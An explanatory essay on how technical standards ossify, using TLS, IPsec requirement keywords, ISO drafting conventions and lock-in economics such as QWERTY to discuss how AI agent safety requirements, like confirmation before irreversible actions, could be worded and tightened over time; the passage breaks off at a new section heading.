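# Early AI safety requirements and the ossification of standards

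## Standards, requirements and what it means for a standard to ossify

A technical standard ossifies when it becomes impossible to change in practice, even though its text allows change. The term comes from internet engineering, where engineers designed protocols to be extended but later found that new features would not work on live networks. People who write safety rules for artificial intelligence (AI) may face the same problem, because they are setting requirements now for systems whose abilities grow every year.

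One possible standard would require an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself using a person's tools and accounts, to ask before it does anything irreversible. Cloudscape (2025), the public design guidelines of Amazon Web Services, already tells designers to add a confirmation step for irreversible actions. Suppose a standards body adopts the rule, hundreds of companies build it into their products, contracts and staff training, and people then stop reading the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, and that only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers caught the one clearly dangerous command each was shown. The testers were not working on their own code, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was promoting an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands.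 Even so, a rule that relies on human attention looks weaker after these results than it did when it was adopted.

One company can respond to such a finding quickly. Anthropic announced the automated check as the new default on August 7, 2026 and began switching individual and team plans a week later. It left the check optional at first for large organisations and for customers who reach its models through other companies' cloud platforms, to give administrators time to review the change. A standard shared by hundreds of companies has no single owner who can change the default for everyone.

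### Requirements, conformance and the installed base

A standard is a document that sets out what a product, process or service should be like. It may contain advice and explanation, but its operative parts are requirements, which are statements that somebody can check a product, process or organisation against. An inspector could check an agent against "The agent must show the user the name of each file before deleting it", but not against "Agents should behave responsibly". A requirement's verb determines how binding it is, so internet standards give words such as MUST and SHOULD fixed meanings.

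Conformance means meeting every mandatory requirement of a stated version of a standard. The version must be stated because an unchanged product can conform to one version and fail the next. Conformance does not guarantee protection. Version 1.0 of Transport Layer Security (TLS), the internet's main encryption protocol, required programs to include a set of encryption methods built on the ageing cipher triple DES, so a program that left the cipher out for security reasons would not have conformed. *Deprecating TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1* (Moriarty and Farrell, 2021) lists this requirement among the reasons for abandoning version 1.0.

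The installed base consists of the systems already deployed under an existing version of a standard. For an agent rule, this includes much besides the agents, such as the settings users have saved. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. Anyone who wants to strengthen the confirmation step has to decide what happens to these saved rules.

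If the new requirement is strict enough, some deployed systems will fail it. Those systems are stranded if they can no longer connect, operate or be sold as a result. Moriarty and Farrell warned that anyone who followed their advice would lose contact with systems too old to support TLS 1.2. They left operators to decide how fast to move by weighing that loss against the risk of keeping the older versions of TLS.

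### The IETF and TLS

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), founded in 1986, writes many of the standards that computers use to exchange data over the internet. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list, and the IETF has no formal membership. More than 7,000 people take part each year, all as individuals, even if their employers pay for their time. Working groups decide by "rough consensus" instead of voting, and the results appear as numbered documents called RFCs (Requests for Comments). By its own account, the IETF neither controls nor patrols the internet. Its standards are voluntary, so equipment makers and network operators choose whether to follow them, even when an RFC forbids something.

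TLS prevents outsiders from reading, altering or forging the data that passes between two programs. It is most familiar from web addresses that begin with "https". A connection opens with a handshake, in which the two programs agree on a version of the protocol and a set of encryption methods. TLS has had four versions and grew out of SSL, a protocol that the browser company Netscape developed in the 1990s.

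| Version | Published | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TLS 1.0 | 1999 | Forbidden by the IETF since March 2021 |
| TLS 1.1 | 2006 | Forbidden by the IETF since March 2021 |
| TLS 1.2 | 2008 | Superseded in 2018, still in use, closed to most changes since July 2026 |
| TLS 1.3 | 2018 | Current version, with a revised text since July 2026 |

A standard can tighten within a version as well as between versions. The RFC Editor's *RFC 9846 on The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2026) announced a new specification that replaces the 2018 text but keeps the number 1.3. The new specification also adds requirements for programs that still run TLS 1.2.

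TLS is a useful case because its history covers 27 years and the IETF debates its standards in public. It is also a security protocol, so its designers repeatedly had to raise security requirements while many deployed systems still depended on the old ones.

### Ossification and the conditions that resemble it

Ossification is the loss of a standard's practical ability to change, even where its text allows change. *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms* (Thomson and Pauly, 2021), a paper for the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the long-term design of internet protocols, gives the fullest account. One of its examples is the Internet Protocol (IP), the format that carries data across the internet. Every IP packet begins with a four-bit version number, a natural place to announce a new version. Although this field was valid, in practice engineers could not rely on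 it alone to select the version. To run the newer version, IPv6, over Ethernet, the usual technology of local networks, they had to give it a different type code in the Ethernet wrapping around each packet.

The failure usually begins with a bug that does no harm at first. When a protocol is new, programmers want working connections, and they may put off or botch the code that handles versions and features that do not exist yet. Nothing tests that code, so nobody notices. Years later somebody sends a new value, and a few of the receiving systems crash, time out or drop the connection. The sender's product is now less reliable than its competitors, and even rare failures are enough to make companies hold a feature back. Thomson and Pauly observe that unused mechanisms fail most often, and that an intolerant system becomes harder to correct the longer it stays in service. TLS had this problem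 with its version negotiation.

The damage can be undone, but the repair can be difficult and disruptive. The Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses, acquired an extension mechanism called EDNS. Some servers did not handle it properly, so the software that queried them worked around the problem by doing without the extension. As more features came to depend on EDNS, operators agreed to remove the workaround together on a "flag day" in 2019. This succeeded, though Thomson and Pauly describe the coordination effort as enormous, and a small number of incompatible servers, with the names they served, became unreachable for most users.

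Lock-in often accompanies ossification but is a different condition. Users are locked in when they keep an inferior option because switching would be too burdensome for each of them. Federal law has permitted metric units since 1866, but American builders still work in feet and inches because their tools, drawings and habits are based on those units, and a builder who switches alone gains little.

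A standard is obsolete when it no longer suits current conditions, whether or not anyone could revise it. TLS 1.0 and 1.1 protect the handshake with SHA-1, a method of computing a short fingerprint of the messages exchanged. Moriarty and Farrell estimate that forcing a connection down to weaker settings takes 2^77 computing operations, well below the modern safety margin. Neither version lets the two sides choose a stronger fingerprint for their signatures, so the only remedy was a newer version. Ossification can make a standard obsolete, since needs change while the standard does not, but a frozen standard may also suit its users for decades.

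Legal entrenchment blocks a change when the text of a standard does not allow it and can only be amended through a legal procedure. Adaptive headlights, for example, dim only the part of the beam that would dazzle other drivers. US vehicle rules did not allow them until the federal regulator amended the rules in February 2022, even though manufacturers wanted to sell them and European drivers already had them. In an ossified protocol, by contrast, the written standard permits the change, but equipment already in use rejects it.

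A group can also deliberately stop changing a standard. The RFC Editor's *RFC 9851 on TLS 1.2 is in Feature Freeze* (2026) rules out further changes to TLS 1.2 except urgent security fixes and new entries in two registries of labels. The IETF kept the power to repair the old version and chose to put new work into TLS 1.3. Such a freeze differs from ossification, although an outsider would see a document that hardly changes in either case.

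Thomson and Pauly leave out cases where someone, such as a firewall operator, deliberately blocks unknown features. They attribute most of the problems they describe to mistakes, neglect and decisions made with too little context, and their remedies generally assume that nobody is trying to prevent change. That assumption is less likely to hold in AI safety, because a company that profits from a lax requirement may deliberately oppose a stricter one. Better-tested software would not address that opposition.

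None of these conditions determines how strong a standard is. Imagine a rule that no agent may erase a hospital's records without typed approval from two named people. If nobody could revise it for twenty years, it would be completely rigid, but it might protect patients well throughout. It would also be hard to loosen, which people worried about commercial pressure could count as an advantage. A company policy that managers can rewrite in an afternoon, on the other hand, may require almost nothing of the company's agents. Email's header fields are also flexible, and Thomson and Pauly consider them a success because they accept new names and uses so readily, but this openness does not by itself stop anyone from forging a message. Requirements that are both weak and rigid are the most worrying, and a requirement that starts out adequate can become both as agents become more capable.

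### Interoperability standards and safety standards

In a 2010 review for the UK government, the economist Peter Swann listed eight purposes of standards. One is compatibility and interoperability, and another is health and safety. Internet protocols mainly serve the first purpose and AI safety rules the second, so whether a lesson from one applies to the other depends on how similar they are.

An interoperability standard makes systems match so that they can work together. If a browser and a server use different handshake formats, they cannot connect. Each side therefore has its own reason to comply, and mistakes in regularly used features are soon noticed. The need to match also makes change difficult, because a party that changes alone can no longer work with those that have not changed.

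A safety standard limits harm, often to third parties. An agent that deletes files without asking will still run, and it will finish sooner. The loss falls on the files' owner, who may be a customer who had no say in choosing the agent and discovers the damage weeks later. Without an inspector, a court or a demanding buyer, the developer may face no consequences. But a developer can usually exceed a safety standard without anyone else's agreement. It can require two approvals where the standard requires one, and its agents will still connect to the same services.

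This makes safety standards easier to exceed than TLS, because strict and lax systems can run side by side and a cautious company doesn't have to wait for the others. In one respect, it also makes them harder to raise for every company, because lax systems can keep running indefinitely without anything breaking, and only the cautious company is left with a slower product.

Interoperability standards and safety requirements overlap. TLS is an interoperability standard that exists for the sake of security, and an agent safety rule affects interoperability once it applies to exchanges between systems. Suppose a bank accepts a payment order from an agent only if the order carries a signed record of human approval. An agent that cannot produce the record cannot place orders with the bank, much as a program limited to TLS 1.1 cannot connect to a server that requires 1.2. The history of TLS applies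 fairly directly to this kind of rule, but it is a much poorer guide to a rule that governs only what one company's agent does before it sends the order.

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), a paper on the government bodies that test advanced models, proposes that different groups of countries negotiate different kinds of standard. It recommends a globally inclusive forum for interface and networking standards, because these gain most from broad participation. It suggests a group that includes both the United States and China for process standards such as incident response plans, and it treats safety thresholds for the most advanced models as a separate category. These categories are rough, since the paper's example of an interface standard is a set of shared methods for interpreting models, which need not connect any two systems. Still, broad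 participation matters more for networking standards, which are nearly worthless with few users, than for safety thresholds, which do some good even if only one developer observes them.

### Where AI safety requirements are written

Requirements for AI systems appear in four main kinds of document. Agent protocols, such as the Model Context Protocol that connects AI models to outside tools and data, specify the messages that pass between programs and can attach safety conditions to those messages. Of the four kinds, they are the most similar to TLS. Formal standards come from national and international standards bodies. Laws such as the European Union's AI Act impose binding duties. The Act leaves much of the technical detail to European standards bodies, so wording drafted by a technical committee can acquire legal weight. Companies also publish their own safety policies, which state what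 they will test for and what protections they will apply before releasing a model. A company can normally revise its policy without outside approval.

These documents regulate different things. Peter Cihon's 2019 report for Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) distinguished product specifications, which cover matters such as robustness and fail-safe design in a particular system, from process specifications, which govern how people research, develop and deploy AI. The installed base of a product requirement is software that somebody must update or withdraw, while that of a process requirement is trained staff, audit checklists and contracts, which a software update won't change.

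*AI governance and standards* (2025), a policy paper from the International Chamber of Commerce, counts regular review, in which the responsible bodies decide whether to revise, confirm or withdraw each standard, as an advantage of standards over other instruments. Regular review helps prevent a text from being neglected, but it protects less against ossification, because a committee can publish a stricter edition on schedule while buyers and regulators keep using the old one and products still conform to it.

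Another proposal is to anticipate later developments when a standard is first written. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) calls for agent standards that allow for skills still emerging, and for the possibility that many limited agents working together could show a general intelligence that none of them has alone. The paper also proposes that insurers, investors and purchasers use such standards to price risk, with licensed private auditors certifying compliance. This would give developers a financial reason to comply, which safety standards otherwise lack. But it would also write the first edition into insurance policies, purchasing terms and audit procedures, and the parties would have to renegotiate all of these when the requirement proved too weak.

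## How MUST, SHOULD and MAY fix the strength of a requirement

A committee can weaken or strengthen a safety rule by changing its verb, and that choice affects how hard the rule will be to tighten later. Agent protocols such as the Model Context Protocol have borrowed the capitalised keywords MUST, SHOULD and MAY from internet standards.

### What the keywords mean

Bradner (1997), in *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels*, better known as RFC 2119, gave the words fixed meanings:

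- MUST marks an absolute requirement, and MUST NOT an absolute prohibition. REQUIRED and SHALL mean the same as MUST.
- SHOULD marks a recommendation. A developer may have valid reasons to ignore it in particular circumstances, but has to understand and weigh the full implications first.
- MAY marks a true option. One company may include the feature because its customers want it, and another may leave it out. Products with and without the feature still have to work together.

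The force of a keyword also depends on the document it appears in. A MUST in an optional add-on, for instance, applies only to products that adopt the add-on.

Bradner wrote that authors "often" capitalise these words, which left readers unsure what "must" and "should" meant in lower case. Twenty years later, *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words* (Leiba, 2017) specified that the words carry their special meanings only in capitals and are otherwise ordinary English. Leiba added that a lot of binding text uses no keywords at all, so an auditor who searched a standard only for capitalised keywords could miss some of its requirements.

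### Where a MUST is justified

Bradner told authors to use the keywords "with care and sparingly". He allowed them only where products need them to work together, or where they limit behaviour that could cause harm. His example of harm is retransmission, since a program that resends lost data too often can clog a network for everyone. He ruled out using the keywords to impose a particular method when products could work together without it.

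An AI safety clause can usually qualify for a MUST because it addresses potential harm, even if no systems have to exchange anything. The advice against imposing methods is harder to follow. "An agent MUST ask the user to approve every permanent deletion" prescribes a method, so a product that relied only on an automated check like Claude Code's would break the rule, even though that check outperformed human testers. "The developer MUST let users restore any file for 30 days after an agent deletes it" prescribes a result, which the developer can achieve with backups, a recycle bin or a method not yet invented. A committee is less likely to have to rewrite the second rule when methods improve.

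Bradner also warned that the security effects of ignoring a keyword can be very subtle. He asked authors to explain them, because most developers did not take part in the discussions behind a standard. The same explanation would help a later committee judge whether a rule is still strong enough, since the committee has to know what harm the rule was meant to prevent.

### How a SHOULD becomes the working minimum

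Suppose a committee writes the 30-day rule as a SHOULD because several members' products cannot restore files yet. A developer can then leave the feature out, and its product will still conform. Bradner expected the developer to weigh the consequences, but his definition does not require anyone to record or disclose the reasons, so an outsider cannot tell a considered exception from neglect.

Buyers ask for products that conform to the standard. Auditors test the MUSTs, because only a missed MUST gives them grounds to refuse a certificate. If the ability to restore files is only a SHOULD, a product that has it gets the same certificate as one that doesn't, even though its developer has to pay for the storage. After a few years, most products meet the MUSTs and do little more.

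Suppose a standard says that products SHOULD have a safety feature, and the committee changes the SHOULD to a MUST after an agent destroys a company's records. Products without the feature do not conform to the new version. The commercial effect depends on how contracts cite the standard. The drafting rules of ISO and IEC (2021), two international bodies that write many industrial standards, distinguish dated references, which mean only the edition cited, from undated ones, which mean the latest edition. If contracts follow the same convention, the change doesn't affect a supplier whose contract cites the old edition by date, and its customers gain nothing from it. But if the reference is undated and the supplier's product lacks the feature, the supplier is in breach as soon as the new version is published. Suppliers can foresee this, so they have reason to oppose the change, and the committee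 may leave the rule at SHOULD.

A milder version of this has happened in IPsec, the IETF's family of protocols for encrypting traffic between machines. Companies use IPsec for virtual private networks. The two ends of a connection agree on keys and algorithms through the IKEv2 protocol. Nir, Kivinen and colleagues (2017) set IKEv2's current requirement levels in RFC 8247, *Algorithm Implementation Requirements and Usage Guidance for the Internet Key Exchange Protocol*. They judged the encryption method AES-GCM slightly more secure than the mandatory one, but left it at SHOULD because many products lacked it. They expected to raise its level once it was widely implemented.

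The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority keeps the official lists of protocol codes. Its *Internet Key Exchange Version 2 (IKEv2) Parameters* still refers readers to the 2017 document for these levels, so AES-GCM has remained a SHOULD for nine years. That has probably done little harm, because the gain in security was slight. The same policy would be riskier for a safety feature that developers had no commercial reason to add, because they would wait for the committee to require it while the committee waited for them to adopt it.

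### When a MUST goes unmet

A committee can also write a MUST that some products cannot meet or that their makers choose to ignore. Nir and colleagues made the AES-CBC cipher mandatory for IKEv2, but in the same document they described small wireless devices whose chips often lack the decryption hardware that AES-CBC needs. They kept the MUST and recommended that other products, such as gateways, also support a different cipher that the small devices can run. A device that fails the standard can therefore still connect to a gateway that supports the second cipher, so its maker has little reason to meet the MUST.

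Prohibitions meet similar resistance. Housley (2015), in *Guidelines for Cryptographic Algorithm Agility and Selecting Mandatory-to-Implement Algorithms*, reported that developers hesitate to remove old algorithms from server software and administrators hesitate to disable them, because somebody might lose the ability to connect, so flawed algorithms stay in service far too long. Housley thought social pressure was often necessary and cited browsers that had begun to warn users when a site used a deprecated algorithm. These are engineers' observations and do not measure how often products miss a MUST.

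Developers are sometimes right to break a rule, as were those who left the required triple DES out of their TLS 1.0 implementations. But once readers know that companies safely ignore some of a standard's MUSTs, they have to guess which of the others matter. An auditor who enforced every MUST could fail much of the market, while one who used discretion would be privately deciding what the standard requires in practice. This is another reason to follow Bradner's advice and write few MUSTs.

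### Advance notice with SHOULD+, SHOULD- and MUST-

Schiller (2005), in *Cryptographic Algorithms for Use in the Internet Key Exchange Version 2 (IKEv2)*, tried to soften promotions by announcing them early. His document, RFC 4307, introduced three labels:

- SHOULD+ means SHOULD, but the IETF will probably promote the item to MUST.
- SHOULD- means SHOULD, but the IETF may lower the item to MAY.
- MUST- means MUST, but the IETF expects to drop the requirement at some point. Schiller thought it reasonable to expect that such an item would remain at least a SHOULD or SHOULD-.

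The plus and minus signs help developers plan their next product but do not affect conformance today, so a product can omit a SHOULD+ item and still pass. Schiller wanted most products to include an algorithm by the time it became mandatory. He kept the levels in a separate document so that the IETF could change them without revising IKEv2. Ten years later, Housley advised IETF authors to give notice of expected changes where they could, and offered these labels as one way to do it. He argued that notice is usually possible because algorithms rarely fail without warning. The move from DES to triple DES to AES, for example, took decades.

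The history of AES-CBC shows how useful the notice was. IPsec uses ciphers in IKEv2 and in ESP, the protocol that carries the encrypted data. In December 2005, Schiller's requirements for IKEv2 and *Cryptographic Algorithms for ESP & AH* (Eastlake, 2005) both labelled AES-CBC SHOULD+ and triple DES, the cipher it was due to replace, MUST-. *Cryptographic Algorithms ESP and AH* (Manral, 2007) then updated the levels for ESP, and Nir and colleagues updated those for IKEv2. Most recently, *Deprecation of the Internet Key Exchange Version 1 (IKEv1) Protocol* (Wouters, 2023) deprecated some disused algorithms, but not AES-CBC or triple DES.

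| Date | Document | Protocol | AES-CBC (128-bit keys) | Triple DES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2005 | RFC 4305 | ESP | SHOULD+ | MUST- |
| December 2005 | RFC 4307 | IKEv2 | SHOULD+ | MUST- |
| April 2007 | RFC 4835 | ESP | MUST | MUST- |
| September 2017 | RFC 8247 | IKEv2 | MUST | MAY |
| April 2023 | RFC 9395 | IKEv2 | No change | No change |

AES-CBC was labelled SHOULD+ in both ESP and IKEv2, but its promotion to MUST took 16 months in ESP and nearly twelve years in IKEv2. The label indicated which way the requirement would move, but not when. According to Nir and colleagues, all IKEv2 products already had AES-CBC by 2017, which seems inconsistent with their remarks about small devices. If their statement was broadly true, the promotion required almost no one to do extra work, but it also changed very little.

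Schiller's other forecasts had mixed results. Two of the four items he marked SHOULD+ became MUSTs. The other two were never widely adopted, and Nir and colleagues kept them at SHOULD only for the sake of small devices. Both of his MUST- items fell further than he had expected. Triple DES dropped to MAY, and a 1024-bit setting for agreeing on keys dropped to SHOULD NOT because well-funded attackers could break it.

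Even so, the labels could help a developer who acted on them. A product that met only the MUSTs of 2005 had triple DES and the 1024-bit setting. One that met only those of 2017 had neither, so the two shared no cipher and could not have connected. A 2005 product that also included the SHOULD+ items had AES-CBC and a 2048-bit setting, and could have connected to the 2017 product.

That better-prepared product would still have failed the 2017 version. Nir and colleagues made the fingerprint method SHA-256 mandatory, although Schiller had not mentioned it and they wrote that new algorithms should normally enter at SHOULD. Attacks on the older SHA-1 were improving, and the industry was abandoning it. To limit the disruption, they also kept SHA-1 mandatory, with the label MUST-. Older products no longer conformed, but they could still work with newer ones, which had to support SHA-1.

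Leaving something out of a standard also sets its level. The 2017 document left products free to use any registered algorithm it did not mention, so old ciphers such as Blowfish and RC5 stayed at MAY until Wouters deprecated them in 2023. Likewise, an AI standard that listed rules for deleting files and sending email would leave an agent free to move money if nobody had thought to add a rule for that.

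### The "Recommended" column for TLS

The IETF can change the status of an item in TLS without issuing a new version of the protocol. IANA's registries list the codes for TLS cipher suites (combinations of encryption methods) and other options. RFC 8447 added a "Recommended" column to show which items the IETF generally recommends that products support. At first the column held only Y or N. An N means that the IETF has not evaluated the item or that the item suits only limited uses, so a broken cipher could carry the same mark as a new one that nobody had examined.

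*IANA Registry Updates for TLS and DTLS* (Salowey and Turner, 2025) added a third mark, D, for "discouraged", without requiring a revision of TLS itself. It gave the mark to 26 cipher suites and 15 elliptic curves, which are mathematical settings for agreeing on keys. The document's online history (IETF, 2025) records that IANA updated the registries on December 24, 2025, the day the document became an RFC.

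Although the registry was quick to edit, the IETF took a long time to decide on the change. Some of the newly discouraged suites use weak "export" ciphers that the IETF had already deprecated in TLS 1.1, in 2006. Adding or removing a Y or D requires either a formal standards document with expert review or approval from the IETF's steering group, so no single official can change a mark. This protects companies from sudden changes, but it also means the registry column can go out of date, much as a standard can.

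A D is also less exact than a keyword. It means that products SHOULD NOT or MUST NOT use the item, depending on the situation, and readers have to check the item's references to find out which. Salowey and Turner require every D to have a reference or comment explaining it. An auditor could use the column to find suspicious ciphers, but could not fail a product for a D alone.

### "Shall" and "should" in ISO documents

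ISO and IEC, which also publish AI standards, use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Nobody can claim conformance while deviating from a "shall", so it is close to an IETF MUST. Their "should" is weaker than an IETF SHOULD because it only marks a choice as particularly suitable, without requiring readers to weigh the consequences of choosing differently.

The word "must" can mislead anyone who moves between internet standards and ISO documents. In an ISO document, it refers to an outside constraint, such as a law of nature or a national rule, and does not create a requirement of the standard. A drafter who copied "the developer MUST let users restore files" from an internet standard into an ISO document, and only changed "MUST" to lower case, would accidentally exclude the rule from the audit.

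ISO/IEC also restrict what can follow "shall". Drafters may include only requirements that somebody can verify, and must not use phrases such as "sufficiently strong". Where possible, they have to specify performance instead of design. In ISO/IEC's example, a standard for tables should require them to pass stability and strength tests instead of requiring four wooden legs. ISO/IEC acknowledge that performance tests can be complicated, expensive and slow. These drawbacks may be serious for AI agents, which can behave well in a test and differently in a customer's office.

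ISO/IEC note that a standard does not by itself oblige anyone to follow it, although a law or contract that refers to it can. A recommendation can also acquire some legal weight. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015) warned in a German newsletter on workplace safety standards that judges or business partners might expect a company to know and observe relevant content that the standard did not make binding. They advised committees to decide clearly whether a requirement is necessary, and suggested that it may be better to leave it out if it is not. This is a possibility and not a settled legal rule, but it means that a developer could ignore a "should", pass its audit and still face a claim after an accident.

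### One AI safety clause at each level

The 30-day rule can be written at any of these levels. In the table, an auditor checks a product against the current version of the standard, using the IETF's definitions.

| Wording | What an auditor could fail the developer for |
|---|---|
| The developer MAY let users restore any file for 30 days after an agent deletes it. | Nothing |
| The developer SHOULD let users restore any file for 30 days after an agent deletes it. | Nothing, unless another clause requires the developer to give its reasons |
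| The same clause with SHOULD+ | Nothing yet, but the developer knows that a failure is likely under a later version |
| The developer MUST let users restore any file for 30 days after an agent deletes it. | Any deleted file that a user cannot restore during the 30 days |
| The same clause with MUST- | The same as for MUST, until a later version lowers the level |
| The developer MUST give users adequate means of recovery. | Nothing definite, because "adequate" sets no test |

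The last wording, which requires "adequate means of recovery", uses the strongest keyword but is one of the weakest in effect, because the auditor and the developer can only argue about what is adequate. An auditor can test the plain MUST by having an agent delete a few hundred sample files and then trying to restore them on the thirtieth day.

Even the testable MUST requirement has gaps. An agent that overwrites a file with blank text has not deleted it, so the developer could pass the audit while users lost their work. The committee could close that gap by adding "or overwrites", but it would have to write a new rule for cancelled bookings or mistaken payments, because a backup cannot reverse them.

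A committee that cannot yet agree on a MUST could add a narrower MUST to its SHOULD: "A developer that does not offer this feature MUST publish its reasons." Salowey and Turner similarly require an explanation for every item marked D. The auditor could then fail a developer for publishing nothing, though not for publishing a poor reason. Buyers could compare the reasons, and the committee would have some idea of how many products would fail the rule, and why, before making it a MUST.

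## Why existing deployments hold a standard in place

After a committee changes a SHOULD to a MUST in a standard, existing products change only when their owners decide to update them, and each owner's decision often depends on what the others do. Economists worked out the main theories of this problem in the 1980s, and their usual example was the typewriter keyboard.

### How QWERTY outlasted its rivals

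*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the keyboard to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The metal bars that printed the letters jammed if a typist struck keys in quick succession, so Sholes rearranged the keys by trial and error. The arms maker Remington took over production in 1873 and completed the layout. At the start of the 1880s, the United States did not have many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival makers soon sold typewriters with no bars to jam and a more sensible keyboard, which put the letters for most English words in one row. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main rivals began offering QWERTY as well.

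David attributed this to touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and was taught on Remington's keyboard. A typewriter was now most useful to an employer who could hire someone trained on its layout, so each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines a better purchase, and each new machine gave students more reason to learn QWERTY. Manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists because rearranging keys was cheap and retraining typists was expensive. Employers had little reason to pay for retraining that a typist could take to another firm.

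Economists use the term network effect for the benefit a user gains when other people use compatible products. Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro analysed markets with these effects, which they called network externalities, in a 1985 article. Expectations matter a great deal in such markets, and David thought QWERTY's small early lead may have been enough for it to win because buyers expected it to.

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, showed how chance can decide which of two competing technologies wins. In his model, people arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose permanently between technologies A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Suppose A's natural supporters value it 5 points above B, and each earlier adopter adds 0.1 points to a technology's value. If B gets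 more than 50 adopters ahead, its lead outweighs the 5 points. From then on, even A's supporters choose B, so the lead can only grow. Until then, the gap between the two changes at random, like the score in a series of coin tosses, and eventually one side gets far enough ahead to win.

Arthur compared lock-in to an island where the first drivers can use either side of the road. Once nearly all drivers keep left, a small payment will not persuade individuals to keep right. The published version of the argument, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), adds that people's expectations about later adopters can make lock-in worse.

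Adopters in Arthur's model never switch, but a committee that raises a requirement asks existing users to switch. In 1985, Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner studied whether an industry could get stuck with an obsolete standard. They concluded that identical, fully informed firms would not, because each could predict that the others would move. But firms that were unsure of one another's preferences could all stay with the old standard even though they would all have gained by moving, an outcome Farrell and Saloner called excess inertia.

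Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, considered what happens when users can only switch to a new standard gradually. The first to switch suffer most from incompatibility because few others use the new standard yet, and this can prevent a worthwhile change. A market can also switch too readily, because people who choose the new standard may ignore the harm to users left on the old one. Farrell and Saloner called this excess momentum. A standards committee therefore has to consider both risks, and a slow transition is not always a mistake.

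### How often do people keep a worse standard?

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have disputed the QWERTY story since 1990. David had cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak keyboard paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. Liebowitz and Margolis rejected that evidence and objected more broadly that economists had conflated several different claims.

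Liebowitz and Margolis pointed out in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that an early choice can have lasting effects without doing any harm. It can also turn out badly even though nobody could have known better at the time. A market has failed only if people choose or keep a worse option when they know of a better one and could feasibly get it. They thought economists had plenty of evidence for the first two cases but very little for the third.

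They also argued that someone usually has a reason to correct such an error. The owner of a better technology can subsidise early users and recover the money from later ones, much as a landowner might offer low rents to the first firms in a new business district.

Liebowitz and Margolis's main historical example is the contest between the home video formats Betamax and VHS. Sony introduced Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. RCA began selling VHS machines in the summer of 1977, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax. Liebowitz and Margolis found few differences between the formats apart from playing time, in which VHS was ahead, although many people remember Betamax as the better one. Betamax lost despite its head start, but most households had not yet bought a recorder, so VHS could win without persuading many people to abandon a machine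 they already owned.

Laboratory evidence also favours the sceptics. According to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for lasting lock-in to an inferior product in experimental markets and found none. Their experiments, published in 2009, were much simpler than an industry with trained staff and long contracts.

David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, replied that the sceptics' reasoning was circular. They assumed that companies would have replaced an inferior standard if that were worthwhile, and then treated the standard's survival as evidence that it was good enough. David argued that a change can benefit a whole industry even if no single company would profit from starting it. He also asked why only the critics of markets had to measure the loss, when the sceptics had not shown that it was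 small.

The case of railway gauges, the distances between the rails, falls between these positions. *Path Dependence*, an economic history encyclopedia entry, explains that new railways nearly always copied their neighbours' gauge, even when engineers favoured another. Established lines were reluctant to convert unless their neighbours did too. Klein (2010), in *Lock-In, Path Dependence, and Efficiency*, quotes a review of Douglas Puffert's history of the subject. The reviewer concluded that railway builders understood these effects and tried to lock in the gauges they preferred, but left open how efficient the results were.

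The sceptics argue convincingly that the long life of an old standard does not prove that it is inferior. Their evidence comes mostly from private markets, though, and Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) acknowledged that less is known about other settings. Committees and governments write many safety requirements, and much of the benefit goes to people who are not customers. Unlike a landowner who subsidises early tenants and can charge later ones, a company that prevents harm to strangers usually cannot charge them for it.

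### A model in which users benefit

A small model shows why this difference matters. Each user's payoff is

*a* + *v* × (the share of users on the same version) − *c*,

where *a* is what the version is worth by itself, *v* is the value of being able to work with everybody, and *c* is the cost of switching, which only those who switch have to pay. There are so many users that one more or less doesn't noticeably change the share.

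Suppose companies' agents exchange payment orders, and a new version of the message format adds a signed record of human approval. The record saves each company money on disputed payments, so *a* is 1.6 for the new version and 1 for the old. The two versions are incompatible. Let *v* be 2 and *c* be 0.5.

Suppose every company uses the old version of a standard. Each gets a value of 1 from the version itself and 2 from compatibility with the others, for a total of 3. A company that switches to the new version alone gets 1.6 from the version itself and nothing from compatibility, and it loses 0.5 in switching, which leaves 1.1. If all of them switch, each gets 1.6 + 2 − 0.5 = 3.1. Every company would gain slightly if they all switched together, but none wants to go first.

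Once a share *x* of the companies has moved, the next one gets 1.1 + 2*x* by switching and 3 − 2*x* by staying. The remaining companies therefore do better by switching once more than 47.5% have moved. At that point, every company gets only about 2.05, because the market has split into two halves that cannot trade with each other. Each company got 3 before anyone moved and will get 3.1 if everyone does.

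The companies can solve this problem by agreeing to switch on the same day. If they trust one another to do so, each wants to keep the agreement, since a company left alone on the old version would get 1 instead of 3.1. Making the new version backward compatible also works, because a company that switches alone can still exchange orders with those on the old version and gets 3.1 immediately.

Liebowitz and Margolis would count the cost of organising the move like any other. If meetings, testing and persuasion cost 0.2 per company, they would outweigh the 0.1 gain, and keeping the old version would be the sensible choice. They also suggest that an owner could subsidise the change, but the subsidy would be large here. If every company looked only at its immediate payoff, the owner would have to pay the first mover 1.9, and later ones gradually less, until 47.5% had moved. The total would average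 about 0.45 per company across the whole market, and the owner could recover it only by charging the latecomers. An open standard has no owner who could fund the move this way.

### When only outsiders benefit

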